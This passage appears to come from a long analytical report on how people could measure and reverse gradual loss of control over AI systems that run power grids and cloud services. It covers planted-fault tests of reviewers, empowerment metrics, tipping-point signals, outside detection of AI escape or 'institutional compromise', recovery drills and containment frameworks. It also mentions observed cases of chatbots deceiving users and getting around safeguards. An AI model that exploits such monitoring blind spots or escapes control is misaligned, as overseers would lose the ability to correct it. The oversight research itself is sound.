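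The company would also need software to discard a planted proposal if a reviewer approved it. If an agent acts unless someone stops it, the company would have to run the test on a copy of the network, and people may behave differently if they know it is a copy.

Test faults need to go in at the start of the process. If reviewers see only what a filter passes on, the catch rate is the share of faults that reach a person multiplied by the share of those that the person reverses. At Anthropic, software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff review 50 of them. If staff picked those 50 at random, a flagged fault would have a one-in-2,000 chance of reaching them. Anthropic narrows the list with software first, so the chance for a serious fault should be better, but a test that used only those 50 transcripts couldn't measure it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that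 people can't reliably catch an agent's errors from its final output alone, so some faults should go into its intermediate steps.

Developers already plant faults to test AI checkers, and the results can show what to fix. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer found about a third of the planted errors when it could look up only one line of a company's accounts. With nine lookups, it found all of them. The reviewer recognised errors when it looked in the right place, so it needed to check more lines rather than judge them better.

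Pistillo and colleagues report that no AI company has published the same kind of test for the people who review what its monitors flag. Research on supervision has a similar gap because most of it, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks. Yet *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 working AI systems in which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

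### Empowerment

These measures each cover one part of control. Empowerment is an attempt to put a single number on how much difference a person's actions can make. It is the greatest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about the later state of the world:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the person's action, S is the later state, and p(a) is how often the person chooses each action. I is mutual information, which measures how much someone could learn about the action from seeing only the later state.

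Suppose an operator's dial has four settings, and each leads to a different outcome, so an observer could always work out the setting from the outcome. Telling four equally likely settings apart takes two yes-or-no questions, so the operator's empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the settings start to produce the same outcome, only three outcomes are left and empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If the controller cancels every change, the outcome is always the same and empowerment is 0 bits, even though the dial still turns and the operator may still have the legal right to turn it.

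In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) used a version of this measure to test whether an AI that helps one person can reduce another's influence. They simulated a user and a bystander, each trying to reach their own goals, in a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. An AI assistant learned to help only the user. Yang and colleagues compared the bystander's empowerment over three steps with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

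Researchers trained four assistants with different abilities in two ways and tested each on 100 random layouts. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the layouts. Both extremes came from the most capable assistant, which could move any box and freeze the bystander in place. It disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts when it tried to infer the user's goal and help with it, perhaps because the bystander's movements got in the way, and in 27% when it tried to maximise the user's empowerment.

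None of the assistants had any reason to harm the bystander. In some layouts the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was because moving it wouldn't help the user. A hospital that rents space on a cloud platform could be in a similar position if the platform's controller serves only the cloud company's goals. However, the percentages only show how often a loss occurred across layouts, not how large it was. The simulated bystander also didn't adapt or complain, whereas a hospital would.

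Yang and colleagues then rewarded the assistant for empowering both people. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, and the researchers had no obvious way to decide how much weight to give each person.

Empowerment is hard to measure in a real network. An operator who can choose among ten commands every hour has 10²⁴ possible sequences in a day, far too many to try. Researchers have developed approximations, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that networks with continuous readings, hidden information and long delays would need better ones. Engineers would also have to know what each command does, which means trying unusual commands on the live network or trusting a simulation of it.

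Measured empowerment also depends on which states count as different. If the controller cancels every command but the computer still logs which one the operator gave, the logs differ, so the operator seems to have two bits of empowerment. Somebody has to decide which differences matter. For a power grid, they would probably include who has electricity and what it costs.

Yang and colleagues measured "effective" empowerment, which is calculated from the actions people take rather than the best possible mix of actions. If the operator leaves the four-way dial on one setting 97% of the time and uses each of the others 1% of the time, her effective empowerment is only about 0.24 bits, even though all four settings work. She may have stopped thinking about the other settings, or she may be satisfied with the one she uses. A low override rate is ambiguous in the same way.

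Even a perfect measurement of empowerment would leave out what people want. Empowerment falls by the same amount whether people lose the one setting that runs the grid on clean power or a setting nobody would ever use. Oberman rejects it as a measure of power partly because it doesn't measure the gap between what a person could originally have achieved and what they can achieve now. Empowerment helps in thinking about a dial that no longer does anything, but for now a company would learn more from measuring how long a change of goal takes.

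### Warning signs of a tipping point

A lake can absorb pollution for years and then quickly turn murky. Scientists who study such changes look for statistical signs that one is near, based on the idea that a system close to a tipping point takes longer to recover from small disturbances. In a simple model, x is the system's distance from normal, and a fraction a of it remains the next day:

x(tomorrow) = a × x(today) + a new random disturbance

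If the disturbances have variance σ² and a is less than 1, the variance of x settles at σ² / (1 − a²). That is 1.3σ² when half of each disturbance remains after a day (a = 0.5) and 5.3σ² when 90% remains (a = 0.9). Slower recovery and rising variance therefore tend to appear together, and as a approaches 1 the system almost stops recovering.

It would make more sense to look for these signs in what people do, such as how long engineers take to diagnose a practice fault or how quickly their catch rate recovers after several experienced colleagues leave, than in the quality of the service. An improving controller makes voltages and response times recover faster, so service statistics would suggest growing stability even while the people who supervise the controller forget how to do its job. But estimating the variance in engineers' performance takes many readings, and a company that holds one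 exercise a year would have only ten after a decade.

Both signs can produce false alarms. If a cloud company takes on customers with more erratic demand and σ doubles, the variance of x quadruples even though the system recovers as well as before. False alarms would be a serious problem even with a fairly good test, because few networks are likely to be near a tipping point at any one time. Suppose 2 of 100 networks are near one, and the test identifies 80% of those but also flags 10% of the others. It would produce about 1.6 correct alarms and 9.8 false ones, so only about one alarm in seven would be real.

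The test could also miss the problem entirely. A large shock can push a system past a tipping point before its recovery has slowed noticeably. A gradual loss of control may also have no tipping point, because regaining control can just keep getting harder.

Kulveit and colleagues list the search for such thresholds as a research priority. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, suggest that methods like time-series forecasting might detect disempowerment before the worst effects, but they don't test any. They also warn that people may not notice subtle losses of control until they have given up their authority. Graphing the catch rate or the time it takes to change a goal, and updating the graph every few months, is probably a better use of effort than testing for tipping points.

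### What outsiders can see

Most of these measurements need information that only the network's operator or its suppliers have. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) examined how much outsiders could learn by analysing publicly available information, a practice called open-source intelligence. They interviewed 14 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and human-rights investigation, and identified 12 kinds of evidence that an AI system might be out of control.

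Bollinger and colleagues describe two scenarios. In the first, an AI escapes and gathers resources. The second, "institutional compromise", is closer to infrastructure drift. An organisation gives an AI system legitimate access, the system gradually goes beyond what its owners intended, and the organisation adapts to it until overriding it becomes difficult. They consider this scenario more urgent to monitor because it needs no new AI abilities. It is also harder to see from outside, since all of the system's access is authorised. There may never be a distinct incident to investigate, and the organisation may not realise it is the victim.

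Outsiders can get some kinds of evidence more easily than others. Anyone can read public code and incident databases. Some network traffic is visible to those with the right equipment or a platform's cooperation. The most detailed records, such as an agent's step-by-step logs, stay with the operator and its suppliers. If a company runs an agent in its own cloud account, outsiders can see almost nothing unless something leaks. Some AI providers also let business customers turn off records of what goes in and out of the model. If a software vendor runs the agent, each customer gets a limited view of its own use, and only the vendor can see when the same problem is affecting hundreds of customers.

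To detect institutional compromise, Bollinger and colleagues recommend examining purchasing records, budgets, company filings and contract changes. An outsider might notice that a public agency buys from fewer suppliers each year, that each new contract gives a system a slightly wider role, or that the agency has switched from calling its work "AI-assisted" to calling it "AI-driven". Such records often go back decades, which provides a baseline. They could help estimate how many services rely on one controller, but they can't show a catch rate or whether staff can explain a decision.

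One of the experts called monitoring traffic to AI providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". It might well expose an escaped agent that needs a provider's computers to run its model. For gradual loss of control, it shows only that an organisation uses AI, which is usually known already. Another expert, with experience in security operations, said of years of attempts to flag unusual computer behaviour automatically that "we never really succeeded at that". Bollinger and colleagues know of no confirmed case of lost control, so they haven't tested their methods against one.

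### What incident reports miss

Public databases of AI incidents depend on a person noticing a problem, understanding it and deciding to report it. If people notice 30% of problems, correctly understand half of those, and report a fifth of what they understand, the database receives 3% of all problems. If they become less attentive and notice only 10%, reports fall by two-thirds although the number of problems hasn't changed. A regulator might mistake this for an improvement in safety. Bollinger and colleagues add that no government or company has committed to investigating the reports.

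The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, looks for incidents itself instead of waiting for formal reports. It searched more than 183,000 chatbot conversations that users had shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026, and found 698 credible cases of AI behaviour such as deceiving users or getting around safeguards. The monthly number of cases rose almost fivefold over the period, though some of the increase could be due to more people using AI or sharing strange conversations.

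The Observatory can find cases that no official database contains, but only if an AI did something odd enough for a user to share. It would miss a scheduler that works as intended but that its owner can no longer practically change, because users would have nothing unusual to post about.

Regulators could fill some of these gaps by requiring operators to disclose their measurements. Pistillo and colleagues propose this for AI companies, with independent checks on the companies' reports. They note that in the most extensive independent assessment so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through.

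Planted faults may be easier for outsiders to verify. US regulators require clinical laboratories to analyse samples whose contents the regulators know but the laboratories don't, and laboratories that don't comply face sanctions. A power regulator could similarly send each grid company faulty proposals that its staff haven't seen. If the company designed its own test, it could choose faults that its reviewers already knew how to spot.

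## Could people take control back after long dependence?

Suppose a power company runs these tests and learns that it has drifted badly. Its staff catch few of the controller's errors, and nobody has changed the controller's goal in years. Whether the company can recover depends on three separate powers:

1. stopping the controller
2. running the service without it
3. giving the service a new goal.

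Being able to stop an AI controller doesn't guarantee that people can run the service without it. If an electricity company stops its controller at noon, it still needs staff, equipment and procedures that work to supply electricity that evening. Being able to run the service by hand doesn't guarantee that people can change how it is run, either. Suppose the managers want to keep more spare capacity for storms instead of always minimizing cost. Staff working by hand might maintain the supply but be too slow to manage the extra capacity. The managers would then still need a controller, and somebody who could retrain or replace it.

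A company can also have the third power without the second. A cloud company might be unable to run for an hour without its scheduler but still be able to train a new version alongside the old one, test it on copied traffic and switch over. By Chin and colleagues' definition, this company has more control over its goals than one with an excellent manual fallback and a scheduler that nobody can change. But it is more fragile, because a bad enough fault in the scheduler would stop the whole service.

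### Restoring power by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) concludes that the attackers had probably been inside the companies' networks for more than six months, stealing passwords and learning how the control software worked. They then took over the operators' workstations, locked the operators out, and opened the breakers at at least 27 substations.

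The attackers also tried to slow down the repair by wiping computers and overwriting the software in the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the operators couldn't have switched the power on remotely even if they had got their workstations back. At one or more companies, the attackers had also set the backup power supply for the company's own buildings to switch off.

The companies still restored power within hours. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that they disconnected the infected computers and switched to manual operation. People had to go to the substations and work there, according to CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, a case summary from a cyber-defence research centre. So the companies had both of the first two powers, but the manual system wasn't a full replacement, and two months later they were still running their networks with restrictions.

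The recovery from the attack on Ukraine's grid is encouraging evidence that people can take over a service quickly, but the attack affected only a small part of the grid. The operators had also been making the decisions themselves until the attack. They lost the ability to see and switch equipment remotely, but they still knew what to switch. If a learned controller had made those decisions for ten years, the same crews could have reached the same breakers without knowing which to close first.

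### When the repair tools fail too

On 4 October 2021, Facebook and the company's other services went offline for about six hours. During routine maintenance, a command meant to check the capacity of the private network linking the company's data centres disconnected the entire network. Facebook had a program to catch dangerous commands, but a bug stopped it from working, according to BTW Media's summary of the company's account.

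The directory servers that tell other computers where to find Facebook then withdrew from the internet automatically, because they could no longer reach the data centres. Withdrawing is sensible when one site has a fault, but this time every site had lost its connection. To outsiders, it looked as though somebody had unplugged all the data centres at once, according to Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*.

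Facebook's engineers couldn't use their normal remote access, and the separate emergency route had failed too. Many of their internal tools also relied on the missing directory. APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook’s Mistakes* quotes an employee who told NBC that "everyone is just sort of standing around".

The company had to send engineers to the data centres. According to its own account, security measures slowed the repair by making the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to alter, even for someone standing next to it. Once the backbone was working, the engineers couldn't turn everything on at once, because a sudden jump in demand could have damaged electrical systems or overloaded the services. Earlier drills in restarting services helped, although the engineers had never rehearsed losing the whole backbone.

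| | Ukraine, 2015 | Facebook, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Switching substations safely on site | Diagnosing a network without the usual tools, and restarting services gradually |
| Equipment | Breakers that people could operate by hand | Routers that engineers could reconfigure on site |
| Access | Staff who could travel to the substations | Permission to enter secure buildings and change secure equipment |
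| How service returned | People did the work of the remote-control system | People repaired the automation |

Nobody ran Facebook by hand during the outage, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could have. For a network like this, a realistic fallback is a simpler automatic system and repair tools that don't depend on the network they repair. Keeping those tools independent could become harder as companies use AI agents to diagnose faults. If the agents run in the same cloud as the broken service, engineers may lose both.

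### How withdrawal becomes too expensive

In both cases, the companies knew they had a problem and had strong reasons to fix it immediately. With drift, the harm each year may be small, and managers have to decide whether that harm justifies withdrawing.

Suppose drift costs a company 1 unit a year, where a unit could be a million dollars, and its planners look five years ahead. If d is the yearly cost of drift, T the number of years they consider and W the cost of withdrawing, they should withdraw when

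W < d × T

Here d × T is 5. If withdrawing costs 3 units, they should do it and save 2. Years later, after experienced staff have left and other systems have come to depend on the controller, withdrawing might cost 30. They would then keep the controller, even though it does as much harm as before. Withdrawing would be justified only if they looked more than 30 years ahead or the harm exceeded 6 units a year.

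Withdrawing can stop being worthwhile long before its cost reaches 30. If the cost rises from 3 to 30 over ten years, by the same percentage each year, it passes 5 after a little more than two years. Suppose the planners at first underestimate the harm from drift at half a unit a year. Over five years that adds up to 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would cost to withdraw, so they keep the controller. Three years later they measure the harm correctly, but by then withdrawing costs 6.

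A manual fallback can keep withdrawing from the controller worthwhile. Suppose drills and spare staff cost 0.1 units a year and keep the cost of withdrawing at 3 units. After ten years the company has spent 1 unit, and withdrawing still saves a net 2 units, so it comes out 1 unit ahead. Without the fallback, it would have stayed with the controller.

However, planners have to pay for the fallback before they know whether they will need it. If they think there is a one-in-five chance that they will, the expected saving is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 units, less than the 1 unit they would spend, and they might reasonably cancel the drills. If they counted twenty years of drift instead of five, the expected saving would be 0.2 × (20 − 3) = 3.4 units, well above what they would spend. So the short planning horizon discourages people both from withdrawing and from preparing to withdraw. This calculation leaves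 out the fallback's value in ordinary outages, which may be easier to justify to a finance department.

The total of 30 units can also make the company's position look more hopeless than it is. Suppose the company has ten sites, each of which loses 0.1 units a year to drift. The company might lose only 0.4 units by withdrawing at each of four sites, but 28.4 units by withdrawing at the other six. Over five years, withdrawing at the first four would prevent 0.5 units of drift losses at each, which is more than the 0.4 lost by withdrawing. The company should therefore withdraw at those four, and its staff would regain some practice. This is another reason to doubt that entanglement with AI has to be irreversible.

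Managers may be able to regain control without going back to manual work. If better programming tools make it cheaper to build a new controller with a different goal, the company could regain the third power without the second. It would still depend on automation, but the automation would do what its managers want.

### What a manual fallback requires

The US federal energy regulator studied whether eight organisations in the North American grid could restart it after a blackout if their remote monitoring and control systems had also failed (FERC, 2017). It concluded that all eight could, but that restarting would take longer and need many more people.

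Control-room staff would send workers to substations to read meters, operate switches and report by phone or radio. Some organisations assign "pinners" to show which lines are live, using coloured pins or markers on paper diagrams. Others track their spare generation in spreadsheets, and one suggestion is to keep a laminated copy in case the computers fail.

Small practical problems could cause long delays. Substation batteries typically last at least eight hours, but all eight organisations expected that a full restoration could take more than a day even with their normal tools. Some had therefore installed generators at important substations. One pointed out that a contract for emergency fuel is of little use if the supplier needs electricity to pump the fuel or to open the garage where its trucks are parked. Most substations also lack the food, water and toilets that workers on 12-hour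 shifts would need.

Drills are how organisations find such problems. One that combined the practices in the study might go like this:

1. Trainers announce a blackout and turn off the remote-control and monitoring functions on the operators' training simulator.
2. Operators phone the power stations that can start without outside electricity, and send field staff to the substations on the route that will carry power to other stations.
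3. Field staff fill in a form with meter readings and report them, using backup phones for part of the exercise.
4. Operators give each switching instruction by voice. Trainers enter it in the simulator to see whether it would have worked.
5. Operators reconnect customers in small blocks and check after each one that they have enough spare generation.
6. Everyone reviews what went wrong and corrects the forms, contact lists and procedures.

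By 2016, a few of the eight organisations had run exercises without their remote systems. They found, among other things, that some field staff would need security escorts, and that people who didn't normally read substation meters needed regular refresher training. Most of the eight had never included the loss of these systems in their restoration drills, so they had plans for manual fallback but hadn't shown that they could carry them out. Other organisations may have been less prepared, because the regulator had chosen ones it considered competent, and many of those had experience of hurricanes or earlier blackouts.

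US rules require grid operators to train every year in restoring power, while field staff with unusual restoration tasks need only two hours of training every two years. Organisations must check at least once every five years that their restoration plan works, but they can use a simulation.

The cost of a full drill is hard to estimate. In 2023, FERC estimated that complying with four emergency standards, including the one on restoration, takes each organisation about 251 hours and $20,798 a year. That estimate covers paperwork rather than drills, but it implies a labour cost of about $83 an hour. At that rate, a one-day exercise for 60 people would cost about $40,000, plus the cost of equipment and of staff to cover the participants' normal work. This is probably a small expense for a large power company. Keeping enough people employed to run the service by hand for weeks would cost far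 more.

These drills were designed for grids where people still make the decisions. A company with a learned controller would also need to practise making decisions without it, because staff can lose that skill or never develop it. Blackout drills don't test the third power, so the company would need a separate exercise in which staff give a copy of the controller a new goal and show that the copy achieves it.

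### Do machines need people more than people need machines?

A common reason for optimism is that AI can't run without people. Workers operate the power stations, make the chips and replace the broken parts, so they could always refuse to keep the machines going. Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* lists what an advanced AI system would need to survive and spread: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. It proposes that people contain a dangerous system by cutting these off.

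But people need most of the same things that AI needs. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, points out that AI depends on power, water and telecommunications while becoming essential to managing power, transport and communications. If operators cut the electricity to a data centre that helps to run the grid, they may also cut it to the hospitals that the grid supplies. People would probably suffer first, because a hospital can't go without power for a month and then start again as a data centre can.

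A hostile AI system that wanted to keep running would be vulnerable if it depended on people for electricity and repairs. That dependence matters much less in a network that people gradually lose control of. An ordinary scheduler has no wish to survive, so nobody can bargain with it by threatening its power supply. People who control electricity and repairs can stop the scheduler, but that doesn't mean they can run the service themselves or retrain the scheduler. They also may not be the people who need the service to change. Electricians could shut down a cloud platform, but that wouldn't help a hospital that wants the platform's owner to change its priorities.

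Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace human labour gradually, which would leave people with fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. Robots that could maintain power stations and data centres would further weaken the argument that people could take back control, although people would still own the buildings and could still cut the cables.

### Plans for regaining control

Gruetzemacher's framework recommends different responses depending on why people lost control. If the loss was accidental, for example because automated systems interacted too fast for anyone to follow, it recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that pause share trading, which people install in advance and can reset quickly. If an AI system is working against people, the framework recommends that officials escalate measures step by step and keep them in place until they have confirmed that the system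 is no longer a threat.

| Severity | Accidental loss: circuit breakers | Hostile loss: escalating measures |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no major limits on infrastructure | Automatic shut-offs, isolated systems, compulsory human checks | Closer monitoring, targeted isolation, AI that counters the hostile system |
| Class 1: serious limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Shutting down networks, cutting off computing power, an international response |
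| Class 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns across several countries, separating shared infrastructure | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

Distinguishing accidents from hostile systems is useful because the wrong response could do a lot of harm. People might reset the circuit breaker and let a hostile system carry on because they thought it was an accident, or keep an essential service off for weeks because they mistook an accident for an attack. They may not know at first which it is. Sensibly, some of the grid organisations in the 2017 study would restore power in separate areas and wait before joining them together if they suspected a cyberattack and weren't sure they had fixed the cause.

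However, circuit breakers are poorly suited to "slow capture", in which people become dependent and lose their skills over years. The framework classes slow capture as an accidental loss of control, and it recommends circuit breakers for accidents because separating the systems involved should stop the problem. That works for a flash crash, but disconnecting a controller from its network doesn't give the staff back their skills. Slow capture also may not produce a sudden reading that would trip a breaker. And the framework requires a failed breaker to leave the system disconnected, which is safe only if the service can run that way.

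The framework's advice on resilience is more relevant to drift. It recommends making food, medicine and power supplies better able to survive a shutdown, partly so that leaders will be more willing to order one. Likewise, a power company with a tested fallback could act on a much weaker suspicion that something was wrong than one without. Gruetzemacher considers this approach politically realistic because governments could start on it without slowing AI development or working out how to give AI the right goals.

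Pendleton and colleagues also want federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations to prepare early. Their agenda applies established practices for managing risky technology to AI in critical infrastructure. They argue for acting now, before it becomes prohibitively expensive to fix problems or change course, and argue that companies can afford the extra protection while investment in AI is so high. This is the same reasoning as in the withdrawal example, where it is easy to act at a cost of 3 but not at a cost of 30.

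*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report from the OT Cyber Coalition, makes 18 recommendations to the US government, mainly about stopping attackers. The recommendations are based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and include stronger basic cybersecurity and wider use of AI to defend industrial equipment. Both measures could prevent an attack like the one in Ukraine, but AI defences would also give operators one more system to depend on.

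Pendleton and colleagues cite utilities as a cautionary example, because utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The Ukrainian case is slightly more encouraging, because those companies could still run their substations by hand after connecting them. But this was probably possible because the manual controls were older than the remote ones. A data centre or power network designed around a learned controller may never have had manual controls, in which case its owner would have to build a fallback from scratch.
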